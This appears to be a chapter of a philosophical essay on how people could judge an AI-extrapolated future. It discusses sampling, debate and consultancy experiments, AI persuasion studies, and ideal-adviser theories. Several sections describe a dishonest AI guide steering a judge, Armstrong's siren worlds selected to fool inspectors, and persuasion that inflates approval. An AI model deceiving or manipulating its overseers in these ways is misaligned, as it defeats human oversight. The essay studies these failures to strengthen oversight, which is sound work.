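### Summaries and random samples

A summary is the shortest presentation and the only one that covers the whole outcome. It can reveal facts that no individual life would, such as a population falling to zero, but it can easily hide severe but rare suffering. Suppose that 999 people in every thousand have a well-being of 8 on some scale and the remaining one is in torment at −10. The average is 7.98, almost the same as in a world without the torment. Bostrom's preview would also give the lowest figure, which would expose the torment, but not how many people were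 in that state.

The builders could instead pick lives at random and show the judge a full account of each. Random samples are good at revealing what is common, and full accounts include details that a summary leaves out, such as what people do all day and whom they are afraid of. If the draw is truly random, the AI also can't steer the judge towards the pleasant parts.

A judge who examines a random sample of lives can easily miss a rare flaw. Suppose a flaw affects 1 life in 1,000 and the judge examines 100 lives. The chance that none of them has the flaw is 0.999^100, or about 0.90, so the judge would miss it about 90% of the time. In a world of eight billion people, the flaw would affect eight million.

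If a flaw affects one life in a thousand, a judge would have to look at about 3,000 lives to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected life. If the judge notices the flaw in only half of the affected lives, the number rises to about 6,000. For a flaw that affects one life in a million, even a judge who never overlooked it would have to look at about three million lives. One person could perhaps read a few thousand biographies, but not a few million.

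A larger sample does not help if it excludes the victims. In Yudkowsky's example, a selfish majority creates sentient beings and tortures them, and a sample of citizens would never include those beings. The judge might also miss a flaw that is present in every life. If everyone in the forecast has lost some capacity, such as curiosity, each biography may read like that of a contented person who happens not to be curious.

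### Guided tours and questions

An AI guide could search all the lives and might find the worst ones within an hour, whereas a random sample would probably miss them. But the guide would be choosing which lives the judge sees.

Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, doubted that an AI that had failed to learn people's values could point out the parts of the future that offend those values. She argued that such a preview works only if the AI's ability falls within a narrow range, because for every important detail of those values it has missed, it must still be able to point to the part of the world where the conflict appears.

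Her objection is strongest when the AI has failed to learn a value, and weaker when the AI understands the value but a mistake in the extrapolation has left it out of the goal. In the second case, a guide could know that people would object to the outcome. An honest guide would tell them, but a dishonest one could use the same knowledge to design a tour that wins approval for a bad outcome.

Letting the judge ask questions takes some of the control away from the guide. A judge worried about cruelty can ask whether anyone is in pain and unable to leave. One truthful answer could reveal a flaw that the judge would miss after reading thousands of biographies. Follow-up questions also help with concepts the judge lacks, because the judge can say what they have not understood.

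However, the judge can only ask about what they can think of and put into words, and a truthful answer may mislead them. Suppose the judge asks whether everyone in the forecast agreed to be uploaded, and the AI says yes. The answer would be true even if the AI had first altered the minds of those who refused. A judge who had never thought of this possibility would not ask about it.

### Short steps and simple rules

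The builders could also present the outcome in steps small enough for the judge to understand, with time to study each one before the next. On Yudkowsky's scale, every step would be at short distance. This is the best way to supply missing concepts, and it gives the judge something like the time that Callard had.

But many small steps can add up to a large change. The person who approves the hundredth step may have very different values from the person who approved the first, and if so, the later approval has the same weakness as Deborah's gladness. The builders could ask the judge to write down at the start which results would be unacceptable, then compare the final verdict with that list. If the two conflicted, the builders would know that the judge had changed, but not whether the judge had learned something or been corrupted.

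Short steps can also hide how large the whole change is. A person might accept each small loss of privacy but would have refused the combined loss if they had seen it at the start. And some outcomes may not divide into steps at all. Lessons about uploading can be gradual, but they will not let the judge experience a little of it.

It would help if the outcome itself were easier to understand. Yudkowsky suggests that a good future would run on a small set of "background rules", with no AI arranging every detail of people's lives. These would resemble laws of nature more than legal regulations. One present rule he would like to change is that people grow old, get weaker and die. People should be able to understand and predict how the rules work, and to learn all of them in a reasonable time. He thinks this would make the future easier to comprehend than any modern legal system.

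The judge could then study the rules instead of billions of lives. But simple rules can have terrible consequences. A rule that lets people do anything with their computing power is easy to understand, but it permits the torture in Yudkowsky's example. To assess a rule, the judge has to work out what people would do under it.

A judge could not count on a future with rules simple enough to learn. Yudkowsky suggests such rules but deliberately keeps the suggestion out of the initial dynamic, partly because it is a guess about what people would want. An extrapolation that worked as designed might therefore produce a future whose rules no actual person could learn.

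### Experiments on judging with an AI's help

Researchers in AI safety have tested whether people can judge answers they could not check alone. They call the general problem "scalable oversight". In a *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors, so the judge does not have to find every error alone. In a *consultancy*, a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

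*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

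In the main debate experiment, people's accuracy in choosing the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, only 7.6 points above what guessing would give. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not statistically significant. The people who read debates started lower, so their gain probably exaggerates their advantage over the consultancy group.

The consultancy result matters for ratification because Bostrom's oracle, like a consultant, gives the judge a single account. The result suggests that people struggle to tell from one AI's argument whether it is defending the truth, which a judge would have to do if the oracle were mistaken. It does not show that people learn nothing from a reliable adviser, because the consultants argued for the false statement as often as the true one.

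Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of several people. When they gave more weight to confident votes, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate experiment, discussing the debate with one another after reading it did not further improve people's accuracy. Confidence was informative but far from perfect, as 75% of participants who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right.

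*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, with judges who either accepted the scientific consensus or were sceptical of it. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, so a single persuasive AI could talk people out of correct beliefs. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right.

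In assisted review, the AI helps a person check a document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool for reviewing cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers used it to check seven requirements, including the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. In a human study (n = 204), the tool improved or maintained precision on all seven and recall on six. Reviewers sometimes relied on the AI too much but caught most of its mistakes.

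Those reviewers had case records to check the AI against. Help is harder to design when people can't easily check the AI's output. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of judges who could see the output of an AI they knew was usually, but not always, right. It concludes that giving such judges meaningful assistance is far from simple.

The older results on debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, were mixed too. As Carro and colleagues recount, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they could not read in full. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate had no consistent advantage over answering directly when the debaters had no such extra information.

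### Why a known answer makes the test easier

All of these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could measure accuracy. Some of a judge's questions, such as whether anyone in the forecast is starving, also have true answers, even if nobody can check them yet. Two AIs arguing about such a question might expose an error in the oracle's account, and the experiments give some reason to expect a modest benefit.

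In a factual debate, the AI defending the false statement has to deny or misrepresent something, and its opponent can point this out. But if two AIs debate whether a future without starvation but also without families is good, both might describe that future accurately and disagree only about how much its features matter. The judge could not then settle the debate by catching one of them in a falsehood.

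It is also unclear what would count as improvement. Carro and colleagues could see whether participants who changed their minds had moved towards the truth. But if a debate persuades a judge that families matter less than they had thought, the judge may have learned something or been manipulated. To score the change, a researcher would first have to know how much families matter.

People could reach 100% accuracy on factual questions and still be poor judges of what is worth having. The experiments do not measure how well people judge that, but they do show that many people are still wrong after getting intelligent help, even when a right answer exists and one of the AIs is arguing for it.

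## Telling horror at a good outcome from detection of a bad one

Even when an outcome has been presented well, a judge who recoils from it may have found something terrible that the extrapolation missed, or may only be reacting to something unfamiliar, and the two can feel the same to the judge. Delight is no easier to interpret, because an outcome can please a judge without being good.

### What 1800 would make of 2000

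Yudkowsky expects false alarms even if everything goes well. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. Abolitionists might be glad to see slavery gone. Others would be horrified that federal law had imposed on every state what they saw as a few white people's opinion that black people were people. Even most abolitionists would be disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to them. He also imagines someone from 1800 watching *The Matrix* or the dancers on MTV.

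That gap is only two centuries, and everyone on both sides is human. A future shaped by superintelligence could be much stranger, and Yudkowsky suggests that people in it might have abandoned private property or made rape legal. A judge who learned that rape was legal would not know whether people had changed so much that nobody could suffer from it, or whether victims still suffered but had lost legal protection.

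The ancient Greeks in Arbital's example correctly see that the future lacks the glorious deaths in battle they prize. Most people today think the Greeks were wrong to prize such deaths so highly, and therefore count their horror at that future as a false alarm.

Both examples rely on our agreement that the later world is better, which we judge by the later world's values. Suppose instead that the defenders of slavery had won every argument and every war, and that by 2000 nobody remembered the case against slavery. The free people of that America would also look back at 1800 and see progress. Parents and schools pass on a society's values, so most societies will approve of themselves whether they have improved or decayed. Later people's approval is therefore very weak evidence of progress.

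Arbital raises a related problem with asking an AI what civilization will think in a thousand years. By then, people might have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains, and they would presumably be content. Arbital therefore looks for changes in thinking that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

Abolition does well by this standard. Many defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about black people's abilities, and few of them had listened to enslaved people as equals. It is harder to name a fact that would have persuaded people in 1800 to approve of the dancers on MTV. The differences between 1800 and 2000 may therefore include some progress and some changes that are only of taste.

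A judge from "America in 1800" would raise a false alarm over abolition only if that judge came from the free population. Hundreds of thousands of people in America were enslaved then, and they would hardly have been horrified to learn that slavery had ended.

The comparison shows that a good outcome can horrify people. Yudkowsky goes further and says that something will horrify us because things will get better. But even if every improvement horrifies somebody, it does not follow that whatever horrifies people is an improvement, since a future full of torture would horrify them too.

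The builders need to know what horrifies the judge, because horror alone may be weak evidence that an outcome is bad. Suppose the judge finds something horrifying in 99% of bad outcomes and 90% of good ones, and the builders initially think good and bad outcomes equally likely. A report of horror then raises the probability that the outcome is bad only from 50% to about 52%. A more specific report can be much stronger evidence. If the judge reports torture in 40% of bad outcomes and 1% of good ones, a report of torture raises the probability from 50% to about 98%.

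### How well people foresee a changed self

A horrified judge may say, "I could never want that." This is a prediction about their own values, and psychologists have studied how well people make such predictions.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they asked 18-year-olds how much they would change by 28, and 28-year-olds how much they had changed since 18. They studied personality (7,519 adults), the importance of ten basic values such as security and success (2,717 adults), and preferences such as a favourite food or best friend (7,130 adults). In each case, people expected to change less than the older group remembered changing. For values and preferences, the gap was smaller among older people but remained among those over 50.

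The researchers also tested whether the mistake could cost people money. On average, one group said they would pay $129 now to see their current favourite band play in ten years' time, while another said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier play that week.

The older people might have exaggerated how much they had changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the study by Quoidbach and colleagues relied on memories instead of data on actual change. For personality, the researchers had a partial answer. They used data on 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, these people scored 0.52, close to the 0.51 for remembered change in the new study. Predicted change scored 0.65. But the researchers had recruited the new participants through the website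 of a French television programme and given them a different test. They also made no such comparison for values, which matter most to someone judging an outcome.

Berreby reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that someone can expect to change a lot without expecting any particular change. Suppose each of five preferences has a 30% chance of changing over ten years. The best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so a sensible person answers "same" five times. Yet on average 1.5 of the five will change, and there is an 83% chance that at least one will. The answers would look like an illusion even though the person had made no mistake. This objection does not explain every result, because Quoidbach and colleagues found the same gap when they asked 1,163 people simply how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person".

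Researchers also disagree about whether the illusion extends to life satisfaction. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) used three waves of a survey of 2,390 American adults to compare the satisfaction people expected with what they later reported. They concluded that most people were accurate or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson examined the same data in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* and reached the opposite conclusion.

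*Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Harris and Busseri, 2020) continues a dispute that is partly about the difference between average trends and individual change. If half of a group becomes 2 points more satisfied and the other half 2 points less, the average does not move. A forecast of "no change" would match that average but be wrong for every member of the group. People may also get the direction of change wrong. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes young adults who expect their lives to get much better and older adults who expect theirs to get worse, with both often mistaken.

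These studies give builders a reason to discount "I could never want that", though not a very strong one. They measure ordinary change over about a decade, and extrapolating someone's values might involve far more. They also don't show whether the change is for the better. A judge who underestimates how much their values could change may also underestimate how easily a bad outcome could corrupt them.

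### Dialysis and the experience machine

A judge may also be horrified because they expect life in the outcome to feel awful. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues published a study of 49 people with kidney failure on regular dialysis and 49 similar healthy people. For a week, participants used handheld computers to record how they felt at various moments. The researchers found no clear difference in mood between the groups. But when healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they expected to feel much worse than the patients reported feeling.

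People adapt to a great deal, and the healthy participants failed to allow for this. A judge who thinks "They must all be miserable" about an unfamiliar way of life could be making the same mistake. However, a normal mood does not show that nothing is wrong. A cheerful patient can still desperately want working kidneys, and people might also adapt to an outcome that had taken away their freedom. Nobody can repeat the study for uploading, because no uploads exist to take part.

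Horror can also come from attachment to what one already has. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

In a 2010 paper, Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking students to imagine learning that they had been plugged into such a machine by mistake and that their whole life so far had been an illusion. They could stay or return to reality. When they were given no details about their real life, 46% chose to stay. When they were told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay, and when they were told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50% did.

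If people refuse the machine only because they care about contact with reality, most should choose to leave once they learn they are already inside it. De Brigard suggested that many people instead prefer the life they know. Preferring the current state of affairs merely because it is current is called *status quo bias*.

The experiment suggests that some of the horror at an unfamiliar outcome may come from its unfamiliarity, but it can't show how much, or whether the horror is mistaken. The students were answering a questionnaire about a fantastic situation. Some may have wanted to stay because of friends and relatives inside the illusion, which may be a good reason to stay. A judge who rejects an outcome because it would break up every existing family may likewise be responding to a real loss.

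### Siren worlds

False approvals can arise even when a judge inspects an outcome carefully. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an evil AI that can only propose futures, so it can do harm only through its choice of proposals. It must attach an honest plan to each one, and its makers will carry out whichever future they approve. The AI would look for a *siren world*, a future that its makers find irresistible but that contains enormous suffering somewhere they will not look.

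In Armstrong's example, the siren world at first seems strange and even frightening. As the judge studies it, its people's way of life begins to make sense, and the judge feels they understand their own values better. Each doubt leads to an answer that deepens their admiration. This closely resembles the experience of Callard's aspirant, who gradually learns to appreciate something valuable. A judge's feeling of moral insight is therefore not enough to distinguish a good outcome from a siren world.

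A sufficiently thorough search for the future that best passes inspection could find a siren world even if no one, including the AI, intended harm, because siren worlds are possible futures. Armstrong also describes a milder case, the *marketing world*, where there is no hidden torment but all effort goes into seeming good. Its people might spend their days telling everyone how happy they are. People in a good world would spend their time on more worthwhile things, so that world might look less impressive to an inspector.

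Armstrong proposes that the builders search less thoroughly. They could accept a future that is good enough instead of demanding the one that looks best, or choose only among realistic options. For example, twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give 2^25, or about 33 million, possible futures. If siren worlds are extremely rare, a set this small probably contains none. This safeguard fails if one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that tries to win approval. Lowering the standard also does not by itself improve anything the inspection leaves out, so if good futures are rare, one that looks acceptable may still be poor.

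If the builders revise the procedure and try again after each rejection, the judge's approval starts to influence the choice of outcome, even though CEV is not supposed to search for outcomes that please a judge. Arbital warns against taking a dozen tries at defining CEV, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Yudkowsky would allow perhaps three tries but be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen.

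Suppose that every version is bad and that the judge wrongly approves a bad outcome 10% of the time, with each mistake independent of the others. The chance of at least one false approval is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%, after three tries and about 72% after twelve, even though the judge's accuracy hasn't changed. If the builders learn from each rejection what the judge notices, they may hide the remaining flaws faster, even without meaning to.

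### How far to discount a good appearance

A short formula shows how much a judge's impression should count. Let V be the true value of an outcome and N the error in the judge's impression of it, so that the outcome's appearance is A = V + N. Assume V and N are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Their variances, var(V) and var(N), measure how widely they spread.

An outcome can look good because it is good or because the error is favourable. The formula divides the appearance between these two explanations in proportion to their variances. The covariance of V with A is var(V), since the error is independent of the value, and the variance of A is var(V) + var(N). For normal variables, the expected value is the appearance multiplied by the first of these quantities and divided by the second:

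expected V = A × var(V) / (var(V) + var(N))

Suppose var(V) is 1 and var(N) is 4, so the judge's errors vary more than the outcomes do. An outcome that appears to be worth 4 then has an expected value of 4 × 1/5, or 0.8, and a 19% chance of being worth less than zero. With a better judge, whose errors have a variance of 1, the expected value would be 2 and the chance of a value below zero would be about 0.2%.

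The same formula applies to horror. If the less reliable judge rates an outcome at −4, its expected value is only −0.8, and there is a 19% chance it is actually good. A judge with large errors will therefore reject some good outcomes as well as approve some bad ones.

Searching through more outcomes makes the exaggeration larger. If the builders generate 1,000 outcomes and the less reliable judge picks the most attractive, that outcome will appear to be worth about 7.2 on average but will really be worth about 1.4. Under the formula's assumptions, this is still better than picking at random.

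A siren world breaks those assumptions. The error is no longer independent of the value, because someone or something has selected the outcome for its misleading appearance. An outcome could appear to be worth 4 and really be worth −100. Even when errors are independent, a spectacular appearance may be almost entirely error if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values.

The assumption that outcomes average zero matters too. Suppose the builders think a faulty extrapolation produces outcomes that average −10, with the same variances as before. The judge's impression of 4 should then move the builders' estimate only one-fifth of the way from −10 to 4, which gives −7.2. They should therefore still expect a terrible outcome even if the judge loves it.

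### Approval produced by persuasion

In the formula, the judge's error is random, but an AI that talks to the judge can push that error in a chosen direction. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how strongly current AIs can do this (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who argued for the position. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In the first two experiments, the AIs raised agreement by about 14 points more than the control conversation did. The effect was 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the topics and had researched them in advance, and 9.7 after coaching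 that let them practise against the AI. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AIs seem to have won largely by making more factual claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, this fell to about 12, and their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were false.

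The fourth experiment tested whether the effect extended to people's actions. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These results show that an AI can raise approval substantially even when the audience cannot check what it says. They do not show that anybody was persuaded of something false or bad, since some participants may have moved towards a better opinion. But if an AI guides the judge through an outcome, the builders cannot treat the judge's approval as an independent check on that AI. An AI arguing against the outcome could presumably produce horror in the same way.

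Ratification differs from the experiments in ways that could make the judge easier or harder to persuade. A judge would know they were talking to an AI, which the researchers did not tell the participants, and would have much longer to think. But the participants were discussing policies in their own country, whereas everybody would know very little about an alien future, and the AIs' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

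The builders could restrict the AI to short, slow messages, although the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters even then. They could also ask the judge again after a long break. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the policy experiments five to ten months after their conversations, the AIs' effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a judge's enthusiasm fades this much, the conversation probably produced most of it. But people also forget good arguments, so the later verdict is not necessarily better.

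### Does the reaction survive factual correction?

The builders can try to find out what causes a reaction before they act on it. They might begin by asking the judge which facts the reaction depends on and correcting any that are wrong. If a judge is horrified because the people in the forecast seem to be in pain, the horror may disappear once the judge learns that they are not. An American in 1800 who opposed abolition because he believed freed people could not look after themselves could learn that he was mistaken. If he was still just as opposed, his stated reason was probably not the real one.

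The same check can expose mistaken approval. A judge might love a peaceful future until they learn that the AI has altered the minds of everyone who objected to that future.

Correcting a judge's factual mistakes to see whether their horror remains requires somebody who knows the facts, and nobody knows whether an uploaded mind feels anything. The supposed correction could also be persuasion, particularly if it comes from the AI that proposed the outcome. Horror that survives every correction may be a sound moral judgement or a prejudice. If the horror fades, it may have been mistaken, or the judge may just have got used to the outcome.

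### Can the judge name what is lost?

The Greeks can say exactly what they find missing from the future: courage in the face of death, and a glorious name afterwards. Others can then check whether the future lacks these things. It may offer courage and fame without killing, in which case the Greeks have overlooked something. If it offers neither, they have identified a real loss, and somebody has to decide how much it matters.

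A judge who cannot name any loss may be reacting only to strangeness. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has described people who still condemn an act after giving up every reason they offered against it. But an unexplained reaction can still be right. If everyone in the forecast has lost some capacity that no language has a word for, a perceptive judge might sense that something is wrong long before they can say what.

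A judge who can explain their horror well may still be wrong. Opponents of abolition in 1800 could name a loss, the right of white voters in each state to decide the matter for themselves, and could probably have defended it at length. Naming the loss only gives the builders a claim to examine. A delighted judge should likewise say what is gained, so that somebody can look for ways the forecast might show that gain when the outcome lacks it.

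### The reversal test

In 2006, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* to detect status quo bias. It applies when someone thinks that changing some quantity in one direction would make things worse. The tester asks whether changing it in the opposite direction would too. If they say yes, they must believe that the present amount is about the best possible, and should explain why. If they cannot, they may favour it only because it is the present amount.

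For example, a judge might reject an outcome in which people are much more intelligent. The builders could then ask whether people should be less intelligent. If the judge rejects this too, the judge is implying that present human intelligence is exactly right, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to leave a quantity as it is. It may already be well adjusted to its surroundings, changing it may be disruptive, and the change may carry unknown risks. To deal with the disruption, they propose a *double reversal test*. Suppose that pollution is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment would raise it by just enough to cancel the effect. Most people would welcome the treatment. Years later the pollution clears, leaving everyone more intelligent than before. If people would not then want to lower their intelligence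 to the old level, they have less reason to object to raising it in the first place.

The test cannot detect sincere values that happen to be bad. The Greeks might say the future should have more glorious deaths in battle than the present, and they would pass easily because they are not attached to the present number. The test also applies only to things that can increase or decrease, and uploading is not obviously one of them.

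The builders could adapt De Brigard's experiment to that case by asking the judge to imagine learning that everyone has always been uploaded, and that an AI now proposes to move them all into biological bodies, whether they like it or not. A judge who rejects this as firmly as compulsory uploading might be biased towards whatever already exists, or might object to compulsion in either direction. A judge who believes that uploads feel nothing could not consistently imagine having been one all along. None of these answers would settle whether an upload is conscious.

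The reversal test doesn't help much with false approvals either. A judge deceived by a siren world wants the change, so there is no status quo bias to detect.

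## Judging the idealized self as an adviser

A judge who cannot tell whether an outcome is good may still know whether to trust whoever recommends it. Most people could not assess a course of chemotherapy, but they can choose an oncologist sensibly and follow her advice. In ratification, the obvious adviser is the judge's idealized self. A judge who has good reason to trust that self might reasonably accept compulsory uploading, even if they cannot tell whether uploading is good.

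Nobody can meet their idealized self, so the judge would hear only a prediction, made by extrapolation, of what that self would say. The judge has to ask both whether such a self would deserve trust and whether the prediction is accurate.

### Railton's advice model

The philosopher Peter Railton used an imagined adviser of this kind to define a person's good. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how philosophers arrived at the idea. The simplest view is that whatever you desire is good for you, but this fails if you want a drug without knowing its long-term effects. An obvious fix is to count only what you would desire if you were fully informed, could understand the information, had experienced every life open to you and reasoned well. But the person with those desires would be very different from you. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose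 informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self would want a hard problem to work on, which has little to do with a good life for the labourer.

Railton therefore asked what the informed self would advise. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his 1986 definition. He starts with an actual person, A, and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of his own body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history. The result is A+, who also never errs in choosing means to ends. A's good is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

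Any definition based on what someone would want under different conditions risks the "conditional fallacy", because the new conditions can change what the person needs. Suppose A is lost in a forest and needs a map. A's idealized self, A+, knows every path and has no use for a map, but would presumably want A to look for one. The judge should check that the extrapolation is based on what A+ would want for A in A's actual situation. An AI that gave present people whatever their idealized selves want for themselves would, for example, give labourers mathematics problems they have no use for.

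*Ideal Decisions* (2005) asks whether something is good for me because my idealized self would choose it, or whether he would choose it because it is good for me. If his choice makes it good, he cannot be wrong about my good, and a judge could only check that the right adviser was speaking. David Enoch doubted that anyone who holds this view has a reason to idealize the adviser at all. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, there would be no reason to replace the battery. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) replies that idealizing the adviser gives him information about what each option would really be like, much as cleaning your palate helps you find out which ice cream you prefer.

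A judge does not have to settle this dispute. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* notes that Railton was trying to say what a person's good is, while CEV is only meant to approximate it well. An approximation can be wrong, so the judge can sensibly look for mistakes in the advice.

### Whether anybody could know enough to advise

In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati each argued that a fully informed adviser is impossible. The adviser would have to experience an event from the points of view of people with different lives to know what it is like for each of them. It would also have to occupy all those points of view at once to compare the lives, but some exclude others. For example, nobody can hear a hymn both as a believer and as someone who finds religion absurd.

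*Against Utilitarianism*, an online essay, describes two ways Sobel thought an adviser might try to learn what each possible life is like. The adviser could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but someone who remembers a thousand lives cannot find out what it is like to have known only one village. Or the adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but it might then reach a different verdict in each life, and somebody would have to decide which verdict to follow.

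Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, explains her version by contrasting two kinds of choice. You can compare liquorice and peach ice cream because eating one does not change your tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity is different, because you already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either fully. An adviser adaptable enough to appreciate both would have no personality of its own with which to prefer one.

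Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. Her argument also applies only to an adviser who knows everything about the options, so it might not apply to one who knows as much as the person can know. *Against Utilitarianism* rejects the assumption that the adviser must never err, and describes similar replies by others. Stephen Campbell would have the adviser compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa thinks an adviser could assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it.

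These replies seem good enough for ratification, since an adviser can be worth hearing without being perfect. But they don't address cases where differently informed versions of the same person disagree. Suppose one version of the judge has spent a century in a body and another has spent it as an upload, and each recommends the life it knows. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that in such cases neither life is better. If the AI reports only one version's recommendation, the advice depends on an arbitrary choice. The judge should therefore ask how many versions the AI considered and where they differed.

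### An adviser who thinks the actual self would be better off dead

Sobel also suggested that the adviser might find the actual self so pathetic that it wished the actual self dead. Many healthy people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. A far more intelligent version of you might likewise rather die than live as you do now.

*Against Utilitarianism* dismisses this as an obvious anthropomorphism, but that seems too quick, because an idealized self is an extrapolated human being and might well keep some human pride. A better reply is that the adviser knows exactly how the actual self's life feels, so it should not repeat the mistake of the healthy people who overestimated the misery of dialysis. But the adviser could still despise the actual self's life while knowing that the actual self is content.

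Another comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* traces the problem to how people measure gains and losses from their present position and typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. An adviser used to a life worth 100 would see a life worth 45 as a loss of 55, while someone whose life is now worth 40 would see it as a gain of 5. An extrapolation could correct for this by assessing each option from the actual self's starting point.

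That correction does not make the adviser benevolent. Shemmer compares the adviser to John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often for John's own benefit. An informed self that wants leisure for itself and hard work for the actual self may just enjoy watching the actual self suffer. Railton could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means caring about someone's good, and a person's good is what he is trying to define.

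Although the circularity makes a definition unworkable, a judge can still look for benevolence in the ordinary sense. The judge could ask what the adviser would want for them if no AI were going to change the world and their life had to continue much as it is. If the judge is healthy and reasonably happy, and the adviser would want them to die quickly, they have good reason to distrust its advice about everything else.

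### "That person is not me"

Rosati's other objection is that a person's good must connect with something the person cares about. An adviser needs empathy to understand how it feels to have a tactless friend, but the person it advises may have none. An empathetic adviser might move such a person no more than the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-loving self would move someone who hates chocolate. If the person without empathy is told what her fully informed self wants for her, she may answer that this self is not really her.

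Rosati was unsure how much this proves. She conceded that the informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, and that it can keep its authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made us look for a better-informed view. Railton describes those concerns in a passage that *Ideal Decisions* quotes. He says people doubt whether something they want is good for them because they feel they know too little about it, themselves or the world, or have not thought clearly enough.

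Her concession seems right. A patient has reason to listen to her oncologist even though they are different people. Fred, the hunter-gatherer, might not recognise the educated man he would become, but if he is worried about keeping his children alive, that man's knowledge of infection would help him. It is less clear why Fred should listen when his educated self recommends giving up hunting for a life of scholarship.

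Rosati adds that becoming fully informed would change someone so much that they might acquire repugnant traits. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the informed self by counting a person's ideals among their motives. A selfish man would then have a reason of his own to listen to a kinder self, but only if he wishes he were kinder. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own ends. Even without deciding who the adviser is, a judge could test the advice by asking which of their own present concerns it serves, including concerns they would have if they were calm and knew the facts already available.

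### Shemmer's constraints on advice

Shemmer sets most of these objections aside and asks what an informed self could reasonably want for the actual self. He imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, a step his information permits but does not require. The convert wants the actual self to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual self to do so, even after learning that his informed self recommends it.

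He proposes two rules for the adviser. Under the *reasonability constraint*, it must have good reason to want the actual self to have the desire in question. Under the *minimal autonomy constraint*, it must give only advice that the actual self could reasonably accept, at least in principle. He argues that anything else would be an imposition rather than advice. The actual self does not have to understand the justification personally, as long as someone it could reasonably trust could understand it.

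Shemmer then looks for a reading of Railton's account that satisfies both. Suppose I am about to drink what I think is gin but is really bitter lemonade, which I dislike. My informed self wants me not to want it. If that means it wants my desire to vanish for no reason I can see, it is wishing a strange mental jolt on me, which is unreasonable except in an emergency. It also cannot assume that I know everything it knows, because then I would be the informed self, and Railton's distinction between us would disappear.

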